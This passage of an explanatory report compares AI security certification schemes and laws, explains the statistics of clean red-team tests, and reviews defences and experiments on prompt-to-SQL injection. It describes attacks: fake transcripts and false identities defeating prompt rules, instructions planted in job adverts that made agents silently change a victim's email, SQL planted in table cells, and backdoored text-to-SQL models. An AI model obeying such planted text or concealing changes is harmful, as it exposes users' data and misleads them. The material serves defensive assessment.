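The HITRUST certification covers only security. HITRUST treats AI safety, which it describes as making sure a system doesn't harm people, as a separate risk. Getting the assistant to leak its instructions would count as a finding under this certification. The toaster conversation is harder to classify, because the technique was arguably an attack on the model but the result was dangerous advice.

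### Three newer sets of criteria

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in 2025. It has 243 control objectives in 18 areas and builds on the association's older matrix for cloud services. The objectives include validation of model inputs and outputs, limits on what agents can do, and periodic penetration testing by independent third parties, at intervals the organisation chooses.

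The matrix comes with auditing guidelines that suggest what an auditor should examine for each control. They are general, so the auditor has to adapt them to the system. For output validation at the shop, an auditor could start with the written procedure, but would then need to follow one model-written query from the model to the database and find where the application checks it.

The matrix is voluntary unless a contract requires it, and the assurance behind a claim to follow it varies. An organisation can answer the association's questionnaire itself and publish the answers in a public register. A higher level of the register adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which has the weakness on red teaming already described. A customer who finds a supplier in the register therefore needs to check the supplier's level.

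AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that connects certification with insurance. It requires outside testing at least every three months, which is stricter than Microsoft's or HITRUST's rule. The tests cover resistance to adversarial inputs, harmful outputs and unsafe tool calls, among other things. The tests for harmful outputs apply to the toaster conversation, and those for tool calls apply to the database and the code interpreter. AIUC-1 has the scope that best fits all three classes of vulnerability.

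AIUC-1's quarterly testing is not stricter than HITRUST's draft in every situation. If a company relied on the quarterly schedule alone and changed its model the day after a test, it could run the new model for almost three months before an outsider tested it. HITRUST's draft would require a test before the new model went into use, though the company's own staff might be allowed to do it.

Outside testers may also leave out important attacks. Their report might cover 500 tool calls but include no attempt to read another customer's order. The shop should agree the list of tools and forbidden outcomes with the testers beforehand, and the auditor should compare the listed tools with those the assistant actually has.

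OWASP also writes standards made up of individual checks. Its AI Security Verification Standard covers AI-specific matters such as prompt handling, control over model output, and agent permissions. Its requirements have three levels, so a buyer can ask for more from a riskier application. OWASP doesn't certify products or testers, and the standard binds a supplier only if a contract refers to it. The contract also determines how often to test and who should do it.

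OWASP's older Application Security Verification Standard covers ordinary software flaws. In version 5.0, requirement 1.2.4 covers SQL injection and other database injection, 1.2.5 covers operating-system command injection, and 1.3.2 covers eval and similar functions. An assessor can test each requirement and record a pass or a fail.

OWASP wrote these requirements for conventional applications, and requirement 1.2.4 relies mainly on parameterised queries, which don't suit the shop's assistant. The assessor will have to decide whether another protection, such as the restricted database account, is an adequate substitute.

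### Testing duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its main testing duties on providers, the companies that develop an AI system or have one developed and then market it or put it into service under their own name. Its strictest rules for applications cover high-risk systems. A tool that scores job applicants, like the one in David C's example, is normally high-risk, while an assistant that answers questions about kettle deliveries is not.

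Article 9 of the Act requires providers to define metrics and thresholds in advance and test a high-risk system against them before putting it on the market or into service. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

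Most of that list predates the popularity of chatbots and reads like a summary of research on image classifiers. It doesn't name prompt injection, although a hidden sentence in a CV is fairly clearly an input designed to make the model err. Shell and SQL injection, also not named, come under the general duty to resist people who exploit the system's vulnerabilities. A provider would struggle to argue that a database open to any applicant met that duty.

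The Act is more specific about records. The technical documentation for a high-risk system must describe the testing procedures and include test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. That is more than Microsoft asked for in item 57, and it gives an auditor records to trace. But for most kinds of high-risk system on the Act's list, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need one. A provider that assesses its own system can therefore base its declaration entirely on its own evidence, which a regulator may later ask to see.

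The Act sets no fixed interval for repeating the tests. Providers must monitor their systems after release, and a substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help a provider organise this work, but it does not create a legal presumption that the system complies.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) to the uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. If a recruitment company shows a customer its "AI Act test report" in December 2026, it may be preparing early, but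 the law does not yet require the report.

Since August 2, 2025, Article 55 of the Act has separately required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

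Article 55 is the only part of the Act that explicitly requires adversarial testing, and its purpose is to find and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms. The developer might test whether a jailbreak gets the model to help with a weapon, but it has no reason to test whether the model, once inside the shop's application, will write a query that returns another customer's order.

The shop's one legal duty to test comes from data protection law. Order records are personal data, so Article 32 of the GDPR requires the shop to have, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether its security measures work. The article doesn't specify which attacks to test for or how often to test.

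### Which schemes name shell and SQL injection

Only OWASP's verification standards, taken together, clearly name both shell injection and SQL injection as things to check, and the plainest wording is in the older standard for ordinary software. Microsoft's Section K, the ISO/IEC 42001 controls and the testing articles of the EU AI Act leave both to the assessor's or provider's judgement. The control objectives of the AI Controls Matrix do too, because they cover validation only in general terms. HITRUST and AIUC-1 come closer, with threats or tests that concern generated code and tool calls, but someone still has to decide to include database queries among the targets.

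Subversion of safety guidelines gets more attention than shell or SQL injection. Microsoft's supplier requirements name jailbreaks, and AIUC-1 requires outside testing for harmful outputs. HITRUST covers prompt injection but leaves most harmful content to other assessments.

SQL injection may be in scope even if a scheme doesn't mention it. Microsoft requires a risk assessment that considers security vulnerabilities, HITRUST requires a threat register, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to assess its AI risks. Each of these requirements gives the assessor grounds to ask what happens to a query after the model writes it. To avoid a dispute later, the organisation and its assessor can agree on a written criterion for SQL injection before the work starts, using OWASP's wording.

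| Scheme | Who is bound | Vulnerabilities named | Proof of testing | How often | Who tests or checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, version 10 (2024) | Suppliers of services involving AI systems | Jailbreaks, data poisoning, prompt extraction | Documents showing a red-teaming process and that the supplier addressed vulnerabilities | Red teaming before deployment; yearly declaration | Supplier tests; independent assessor or ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks |
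| Microsoft, version 12 (2026) | Suppliers that develop, install or run AI systems for Microsoft | The same three | Documented mitigations; risk assessment with evidence of testing; no red teaming required | Yearly declaration | As in version 10 |
| HITRUST AI security certification | AI application and platform providers that seek it | 13 threats, including prompt injection, excessive agency and harmful code generation | Security assessment reports and evidence of action on the results (draft text) | Before new models or major infrastructure changes, then at least yearly | Organisation or outsiders test; external assessor samples the reports |
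| AI Controls Matrix | Organisations that adopt it or agree to it by contract | General wording on input and output validation | Evidence for each control, with auditing guidelines | Periodic penetration tests | Independent penetration testers; self-assessment or outside audit |
| AIUC-1 | Providers of AI agents that seek it | Adversarial inputs, harmful outputs, unsafe tool calls | Results of outside tests | At least every three months | Third-party testers |
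| OWASP verification standards | Organisations that adopt them or agree to them by contract | AI-specific weaknesses; SQL, command and code injection in the older standard | A result for each requirement | Set by contract | Set by contract; OWASP certifies nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that seek it or agree to it by contract | None of the three classes | Documented verification and validation methods; no specific control on red teaming | Yearly surveillance audits, but no interval for attack tests | Certification body audits the management system |
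| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers | Data and model poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks, model flaws | Signed and dated test reports, with logs | Before release and after substantial modification, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually the provider; an outside body for some systems |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model providers | None; the duty refers to systemic risks | Documented adversarial testing | No fixed interval; in force since August 2025 | Model provider; the Commission enforces |

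## What a passed test can prove

Several of these schemes accept a test report as proof. Suppose the shop gives its assessor a report in which 300 attacks on the assistant all failed. What the assessor can conclude depends on why they failed. If the database account had no permission to read other customers' orders, the next attempt to read them will fail too, however the attacker words it. If the model refused all 300 times, the assessor still has to estimate from that count how often it might comply.

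### Why SQL injection has a structural remedy

Because SQL has a grammar, a database can process a parameterised query in two steps. It first parses the fixed text, which determines which table to read and on what condition. It then receives the missing value, such as an order number. If an attacker enters a command to delete the table instead of a number, the database searches for an order whose number matches that text and finds none.

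A reviewer can confirm this protection by reading the code. One line that passes the order number as a parameter covers every order number anyone could type, including those no tester would think of. The reviewer also has to check that no other part of the application builds the query by joining pieces of text. But parameterisation only prevents the order number from changing the structure of the query. If the model fills in another customer's order number, a parameterised query will still return the yellow kettle. The application, not the model, therefore has to take the customer's identity from the login and add it to the query's condition.

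*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares SQL injection with buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, two other old flaws in which a computer treats an attacker's data as instructions. According to the paper, attempts to recognise malicious input failed, and developers succeeded by enforcing a boundary between data and instructions. Ordinary language has no syntax that separates the two, and a model learns in training to follow instructions wherever they appear. Auditors therefore have to measure how readily it obeys instructions in a pasted document.

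David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it encourages developers to look for an equivalent of the parameterised query. He warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and against lists of forbidden phrases, which attackers can always reword. He prefers to call the model a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C considers language models inherently confusable. If the remaining risk is too high for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

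*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats building a boundary inside the model as an open research problem, but adds that such a boundary would probably not be enough. A poisoned document can supply a false account number for a payment without containing any instruction.

### Guarantees from outside the model

Permissions are the simplest guarantee. David C relays a rule from a discussion between two developers that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The shop's assistant reads delivery notes written by customers, so it should be able to do only what those customers can. A database account limited to the signed-in customer's rows meets this rule for orders, whatever query the model writes.

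The shop can isolate code in a similar way by running chart scripts in a sandbox, a closed environment with no network connection and no access to the server's own files. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for any agent that runs Python. But it points out that a malicious script can still explore the sandbox and leak data through the chart it draws, so the shop would also need to limit which data it passes to the script.

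Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe designs that limit what the model can do after reading untrusted text. Their rule is that such text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. For an agent that answers questions from a database, the model can write the query and the analysis script before any data comes back. Ordinary software then runs both, and the model never reads the results, so a sentence hidden in a delivery note could not influence it. But the assistant also cannot tell from a result that it needs a second query. The customer's own message still reaches the model, so the shop would still need the restricted account and the sandbox.

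Fixing the plan in advance is weaker protection for an assistant that runs shell commands. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even if the model commits to using only the commands that find and move files, an injected instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. They prefer to have a separate model read each file and return only a yes or no, or a category from a fixed list. A malicious file can then affect only how the assistant treats that one file.

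### The argument for one design, and its cost

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design for agents that must work with outside text. Every piece of data carries two labels, one recording whether an outsider could have written it and one recording who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces takes the strictest combination of their labels, so a summary of a trusted and an untrusted document is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both documents may read it. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy, such as a ban on bank transfers that untrusted text has influenced.

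If FIDES used only labels, one outside email would make the rest of the conversation untrusted and block most useful actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool or have a second model without tools read the contents. Developers can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no and decide that this is too little information to carry an attack.

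FIDES would block the transfer even if an attacker completely fooled the model. An attacker who controls only outside text can influence an action only through that text or something derived from it. The software labels the text untrusted when it arrives, and anything the agent derives from it carries the same label. The policy check then refuses the action because of the label, regardless of the wording.

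This argument holds only if the labels are right and the check covers every tool. Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework in May 2026. It treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). If the shop forgot to label its delivery notes, the attack on the chart script could work again. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* states that the experimental version in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, doesn't yet cover all tools.

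According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), designers often relax such guarantees to keep a system usable, and reviewers should concentrate on these exceptions. FIDES, for example, does not stop someone from inferring a little about confidential data by seeing which tools an agent calls.

FIDES also assumes that the user is honest. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, excludes jailbreaks and direct prompt injection from the guarantee. At the shop, FIDES could stop a delivery note from influencing a script. It wouldn't stop a customer who claims to be a manager, so the database account has to. It wouldn't prevent the toaster answer either, because that answer involves no action to block.

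Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and 36 attacker goals. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. When FIDES ran with its policy check switched off, 21 succeeded because the planning model sometimes opened the variables. None succeeded with the check on. The general guarantee comes from the argument, which this result supports by showing that the software worked as designed on these cases.

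Without any attacks, FIDES with its policy check completed between 41% and 59% of tasks in the four environments, while the ordinary agent completed between 70% and 99%. Part of this gap was unavoidable, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. GPT-4o's mistakes with variables caused another part. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, completion of the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, so the gap may well be smaller with current models.

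Kolluri and colleagues object that this comparison is unfair to designs like FIDES, because real agents without such a guarantee ask a person to approve each consequential action. In their test using o3-mini with no approvals allowed, the ordinary agent completed 24% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Fewer approval requests may also improve security, since people who see too many tend to approve them without reading.

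A strict design can make an agent useless on open-ended work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it goes. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, writes its program in advance. It completed none of the tasks with any of the four models tested, and no attack on it succeeded. An assistant that does nothing passes every attack test, so an assessor should also ask how many ordinary tasks the tested version completed.

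### From a clean test to an upper bound

Nobody has an argument like this for the toaster question, so the shop has to test repeatedly and count. Suppose every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

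With 300 clean attempts, the upper bound is 1%. If the true rate were 1%, all 300 attempts would fail slightly less than 5% of the time, so higher rates are hard to believe. A rate of 0.5% is still quite plausible, because it would produce the same result 22% of the time.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns that finding no events doesn't show that a treatment never causes them. The exact formula is better for smaller samples. If ten attempts produce no events, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* favours a general formula because it allows other confidence levels, such as 99%, where the upper bound is about 4.6/*n*.

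A bound of 10% after 30 clean attempts mostly reflects how small the test was and is not an estimate of the success rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make a side effect that no trial detected look more common than it is.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table applies this formula to the highest success rate that each clean test does not rule out.

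| Clean attempts in the test | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The shop would need to run about 5,840 test attacks with no successes to show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once.

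Real attempts are rarely independent. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, attacks on coding agents that used Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the later rates would have been about 38% and 99%. A likely explanation is that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others, so later attempts were mostly against the hard ones. The formula can therefore overestimate the average success rate across many scenarios and underestimate it for the weakest of them.

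### What the bound covers

The bound applies only to the collection of attacks from which the test was drawn, and only if the sample was random, as with the shop's query log. If every attack in the collection is in English, 300 failed attacks don't limit how often attacks in Portuguese might succeed.

A system that blocks a fixed set of attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter reduced the success rate of a fixed attack to 0.0%, but newly generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time against the same model and filter. The experiments on safety guidelines also show what attackers achieve when they adapt.

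Repeated runs of one prompt add less information than new prompts. Running each prompt several times is sensible because a model's replies usually vary, but 30 prompts run ten times each are not 300 independent attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per prompt and *ρ* measures how alike their results are. With ten runs per prompt and a *ρ* of only 0.1, 300 runs are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%.

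A test in which no attack succeeds gives no way to estimate *ρ*, because all the results are the same. *Cortex* (2026) warns that software will report no uncertainty if it calculates a margin of error by resampling identical results. The cautious choice is to count prompts rather than runs. If none of 30 randomly chosen prompts succeeded in ten runs each, the share of prompts that would succeed within ten runs could still be as high as 9.5%.

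The count changes again if a tester adapts each message to the last reply. An expert who sends a hundred such messages has made one attempt by Kaur's count. If five separate campaigns all fail, the success rate per campaign could still be as high as 45%. But one campaign can be far more informative than one prompt. In Kaur's example, a team would break 90% of vulnerable systems and 10% of sound ones, so its failure reduces the odds that the tested system is vulnerable by a factor of nine. If the team would instead break 85% of sound systems, its failure reduces the odds by only a third.

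To learn whether its attacks can detect a weakness, the shop can run them on a test copy of the assistant that still has the old database account. If they retrieve the kettle there but not from the repaired version, the shop has evidence that the repair worked. Narisetty and colleagues had no such contrast in their office tasks, where a small model ignored every injected instruction even without a defence. The 0% attack success rate they recorded with a defence was therefore not evidence that the defence worked.

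A person or program also has to detect the successful attacks, which is harder with toaster answers than with canaries. If the reviewer catches only half of the real breaches, a 1% bound on the rate of detected breaches becomes a 2% bound on the actual rate. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a scoring program reported many jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

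The bound no longer applies once the model is updated. Li and colleagues tested the same defence, which marks off outside text, on several models. Attacks succeeded 28% of the time with GPT-4o and 4% with Claude Sonnet 3.5. With Llama 3.3, they succeeded slightly more often with the defence than without it. If the shop switches models, it has to start counting clean attempts from zero again. Changes to the system prompt, tools or filters can also restart the count, as can an unannounced update by the supplier.

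### Which claims need a record and which need a rate

Kaur argues against dismissing clean tests altogether. A run of 299 clean attempts is enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 100 with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, the shop would need almost 300,000 clean attempts, which is more than Kaur considers practical. One failure in 100,000 may be tolerable for toaster advice, but an attacker needs to succeed only once to copy the whole customer database.

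The shop should therefore provide code or configuration as evidence for any claim that something cannot happen, and a measured rate for any claim that something rarely happens.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the order-number field cannot change the query | Code that passes the number as a parameter | Another part of the application that joins text into a query |
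| The assistant cannot read another customer's orders | Database permissions and their change history | A switch to a broader account |
| Chart scripts cannot send data over the network | Sandbox settings | A new network exception |
| Delivery notes cannot cause a script to run | Labels, policy and a complete list of tools | An unlabelled source or a tool outside the check |
| The assistant seldom gives repair instructions | Success rate and upper bound, with the attack set and model version | A new model or a new kind of attack |
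| The filter catches most injected text | Detection rate on attacks drawn from a stated collection | Attacks unlike those in the collection |

Claims in the first four rows still need a few tests, because the documented settings may differ from those in use. If a canary attack succeeds, the claim is false, however good the documents look. If the attack fails, the assessor has some confirmation that the control is switched on, and a thousand more failed attacks would add little. For the last two rows, the number of attempts matters a great deal, and the shop should report it along with the bound.

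## Experiments on SQL injection through a language model

The shop's kettle test closely resembles an experiment by researchers in Lisbon. Their 2023 paper, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues), coined the term prompt-to-SQL injection for inputs that lead a model to write a harmful database query. *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), presented at the software engineering conference ICSE, added tests of real applications.

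### The Lisbon experiments

The group built a job site with a chatbot and two database tables, one of users' contact details and one of job adverts. LangChain, a popular framework for connecting models to other software, gave the model the user's question and the layout of the tables. LangChain then ran the query the model wrote and gave it the results to write an answer from. One version of the chatbot ran a single query per question, and another, an agent, could run several. The database account could read, change or delete anything, so the model was the only safeguard.

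With LangChain's standard prompt, GPT-3.5 deleted a table, changed a phone number and listed every user's details whenever someone asked. The researchers then added rules to the prompt. A rule against changing data worked when they told the chatbot to ignore its instructions and delete the users table, but it failed when they added a fake transcript in which the chatbot had already carried out the same command. Another rule limited answers to the signed-in user's own data, and it failed when the attacker claimed to be someone else. The fake transcript and the false identity both worked in all 20 runs.

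Two more attacks used text stored in job adverts. One advert contained a false answer saying that there were no jobs. The single-query chatbot repeated it to other users every time, and the agent did so in 60% of runs. The other advert contained instructions for the agent to replace a user's email address with the attacker's, then answer the original question without mentioning the change. This worked in every run, and the attacker could use the new address to reset the victim's password.

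The group repeated the attacks on seven models, two of which were too unreliable to run as agents. All the attacks worked on the other five, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the email address and then either revealed the attack or kept repeating the update. Pedro and colleagues call this partial completion, but an auditor should count it as a successful attack because the record changed. The group couldn't reproduce the email attack on GPT-4 in 2023 but could by 2025, so the earlier failure may have had more to do with their prompts than with the model.

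The researchers hired two security analysts to test real applications and gave each of them up to three hours per application. The analysts attacked five open-source products, which ran on the researchers' machines and used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Not every attack was possible on every product, which left 23 combinations of attack, product and model, and the analysts succeeded in 22 of them.

The researchers also trained a small model to write attack prompts and gave it 40 tries at each combination. It succeeded in 11 of the 23 combinations, 9 of the 11 with GPT-3.5 but only 2 of the 12 with GPT-4. The analysts succeeded in all 12 with GPT-4. If the shop had used only the automated tool, it might have concluded that moving to GPT-4 had fixed most of the problem.

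Ordinary software limits were more dependable. The code of one product, Dataherald, rejected write queries, which prevented both the direct deletion and the email attack. Another product ran only one query per question, which also prevented the email attack. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), in *Words Become SQL*, regard GPT-4's greater resistance as incidental and consider controls outside the model necessary. But Dataherald's write block did not stop the false-answer attack, which needs only a normal read query.

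### Four defences and their cost

The 2023 and 2025 versions each tested four defences, with three in common. Database permissions had worked in the 2023 version, but the 2025 version replaced them with a query checker because the group wanted defences that could be built into LangChain, and permissions have to be set in the database.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks it stopped | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
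| Database permissions (2023) | The chatbot's account can only read | Deletions and changes, including the email attack | Negligible |
| Query checker (2025) | Software rejects anything except a read query | The same | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Query rewriting | Software replaces a sensitive table with the rows this user may see | Reading other users' data | 1.87 milliseconds |
| Preloading | The application puts the user's own data in the prompt | Reading other users' data | 0.7 milliseconds, plus the cost of a longer prompt |
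| LLM guard | A second model inspects query results for planted instructions | The false answer and the email attack | About 0.4 seconds |

Preloading is weaker than it looks in the table. It lets the model answer some questions without a query, but an attacker can still ask for one unless the developer also removes or restricts the database connection.

The guard is the only one of the five that relies on a model's judgement. In its best form it caught all but five of 1,120 malicious prompts (99.55%) and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. Many of the malicious prompts were a model's rewordings of the analysts' prompts, so they are much less informative than 1,120 separate attacks. The analysts had also written theirs to fool the chatbots, not the guard. Zero false alarms in 150 results is compatible with a rate of up to 2%. The guard may also be slower than the table suggests,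 because the 2025 version gives 0.43 seconds per check but a total of 64 seconds for 60 prompts, which is just over a second each.

### Tests on newer models

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) treats SQL injection as one of a family of attacks in which an attacker's text passes through a language model and reaches a sink that web attackers have long exploited, such as a database, a command tool or a browser.

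They reviewed the Lisbon work on SQL injection but ran no SQL attacks themselves. Their success rates are for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that outsiders can't reach. These rates don't apply to SQL injection, but they show how much results can vary between models in the same application.

The test application, TicketOracle, answered questions about concerts and had a tool that could fetch any web address. In April 2026, the researchers tried four direct attacks on seven models, with ten trials of each. Llama 3.3 70B carried out every attack in every trial, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 carried out none. Simple prompts like those from Lisbon no longer worked reliably on the newer models, and the researchers didn't try to improve them, so the zeros apply only to those prompts. The ten trials also weren't independent, because they all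 took place in a single conversation, in which Claude's refusals grew shorter each time.

A fifth attack hid an instruction in a concert review. When the prompt contained a list of permitted addresses, the attack's successes fell from five in ten trials to none for GPT-oss 120B but rose from six to all ten for Llama. Ten trials are too few to establish that the list made Llama more vulnerable, but the list clearly didn't protect it.

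In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SQL injection on recent models. They attacked four open-source data agents and two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and BigQuery's conversational agent. A data agent answers analytical questions by writing SQL and, in most products, Python. In one of the paper's 14 techniques, an attacker plants SQL in a table cell or column comment, and the model copies that SQL into its next query. The researchers wrote 25 attacks of this kind, using five designs on five databases, and did not revise them after seeing the results.

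| System | Model | Success rate for planted SQL |
|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT (open source) | GPT-5.2 | 48% |
| DB-GPT | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% |
| DB-GPT | Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 24% |
| DB-GPT | DeepSeek V3.2 | 24% |
| BigQuery | Google's own service | 24% |
| Databricks Genie Code | Databricks' own service | 0% |

GPT-5.2 resisted every attack on TicketOracle, but 12 of the 25 attacks here succeeded against it. The applications and attacks were different, and Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even one confined to a single reply. An assessor therefore can't accept the use of GPT-5.2 as evidence about a particular database assistant. With so few attacks, the difference between 48% and 24% could be due to chance. The 0% success rate for Databricks is encouraging, but even if the 25 attempts were independent, a true rate of up to 11% would still be possible.

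A low rate can also mean that the agent barely works. The open-source agent DataInterpreter looked fairly safe because it often failed to connect to the database.

Some attacks needed only permitted queries. For example, a user can ask for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total without the North, where only one taxpayer lives, and subtract to find that person's tax. Attacks of this kind succeeded in 12% of attempts on BigQuery, none on Databricks, and between 8% and 44% on the open-source agents. Other requests led to queries that needed a great deal of computation. One agent stopped responding for half an hour when a request made it join two tables of 13.8 million rows each.

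### Models that someone has poisoned

An attacker can also tamper with the model before the shop installs it. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) describes how a dishonest insider at a supplier could add training examples that pair a trigger sentence with a malicious query. The model may still do well on normal tests. In *TrojanSQL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used such triggers to make systems write queries that ignored the user's conditions or revealed other data.

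Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?*, made the triggers harder to notice. One was a second question mark at the end of a question, which an ordinary customer might type by accident. The poisoned models responded in one of four ways:

- they turned the query's condition into a comment, so the database ignored it
- they added a condition that is always true
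- they appended a command to delete the table
- they told the database to wait for a very long time

An attack counted as a success only if the query contained the planted change and ran. Poisoning 0.44% of the training data, about 31 examples in a set of 7,000, gave a success rate of 79.41%. The models tested were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the result doesn't suggest that any hosted commercial model is poisoned. The result matters to the shop if the shop downloads a ready-made SQL model from a public site. Testing with normal questions probably won't reveal an unknown trigger, so the shop needs both a record of the model's origin and database controls that work whatever the model writes.

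### Which database controls still work

Advice on parameterised queries varies. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) lists parameterised queries, read-only execution and output checks among the countermeasures to SQL injection. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider parameterised queries insufficient when the model generates the structure of the query. Pedro and colleagues recommend using them instead of model-written SQL.

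When the model writes the whole statement, parameters have no fixed wording to protect, and the database receives a complete, valid query. The kettle query is well formed, and a manager could legitimately run it. Tools that look for user input breaking out of its place in a query can't flag it either, because there is no fixed query for the input to break out of. An auditor who finds "parameterised queries" in a list of controls should therefore check whether the model writes the SQL.

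The four main alternatives stop different things:

| Control | Reading another customer's order | Deleting or changing records | Very slow queries | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | Doesn't stop it | Stops it | Doesn't stop them | The account can't call stored functions that write |
| Row-level permissions | Stop it | Limit it to the customer's own rows, unless the account is also read-only | Don't stop them | Every sensitive table has a policy, and the account isn't exempt |
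| Query parsing | Stops it if the software adds the customer condition itself | Stops it if the software allows only reads | Stops those that match its rules | The software covers every table and reads SQL exactly as the database does |
| Fixed query templates | Stop it if the application supplies the customer's identity | Stop it if no template writes | Stop most of them | The model has no other way to send a query |

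PostgreSQL, the database in Pedro and colleagues' experiment, has supported row-level policies since 2016, although they wrote in 2023 that permissions apply only to whole tables and used query rewriting to protect individual rows. By default, these policies don't apply to a table's owner or to an administrator account, so the shop could switch on a policy and still be unprotected. A policy can also fail if all customers share one database account. Applications often identify the signed-in user by setting a session variable, which a model-written query may be able to change. In PostgreSQL, even a read query can do this. The shop has to record the customer's identity somewhere the query can't alter.

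Rewriting queries gives similar protection if the software does it properly. The database first selects the signed-in customer's orders, then runs the model's query on only those rows. Even if a poisoned model leaves every condition out of its query, the query can read only that customer's orders. However, the developer has to list the sensitive tables in a configuration file, and tables added later may be missing from it.

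Fixed templates give the model the least freedom. The assistant picks a template, such as "delivery status", and fills in an order number, and the application adds the customer's identity from the login. Leaving out the identity is a serious mistake. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite a public chatbot that looked up orders through a fixed function and gave a customer's address to anyone who guessed the order number. Templates also limit the assistant to questions the developers expected, which seems acceptable for a shop whose customers mostly ask where their orders are.

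Whichever control the shop chooses, it should also set a time limit on queries and give the assistant a read-only account unless it has to change records. None of these measures stops a planted false answer, because the model reads it in the result of a permitted query.

### A test procedure for the shop

The experiments suggest the following procedure, which the shop should run on a copy of its database with invented customers.

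1. **List every path to the database.** The shop's list starts with the model-written queries, but the chart scripts may open a connection of their own. It should also include every place where outsiders can write text the model will later read, such as delivery notes and reviews, and the column comments that describe the tables to the model.

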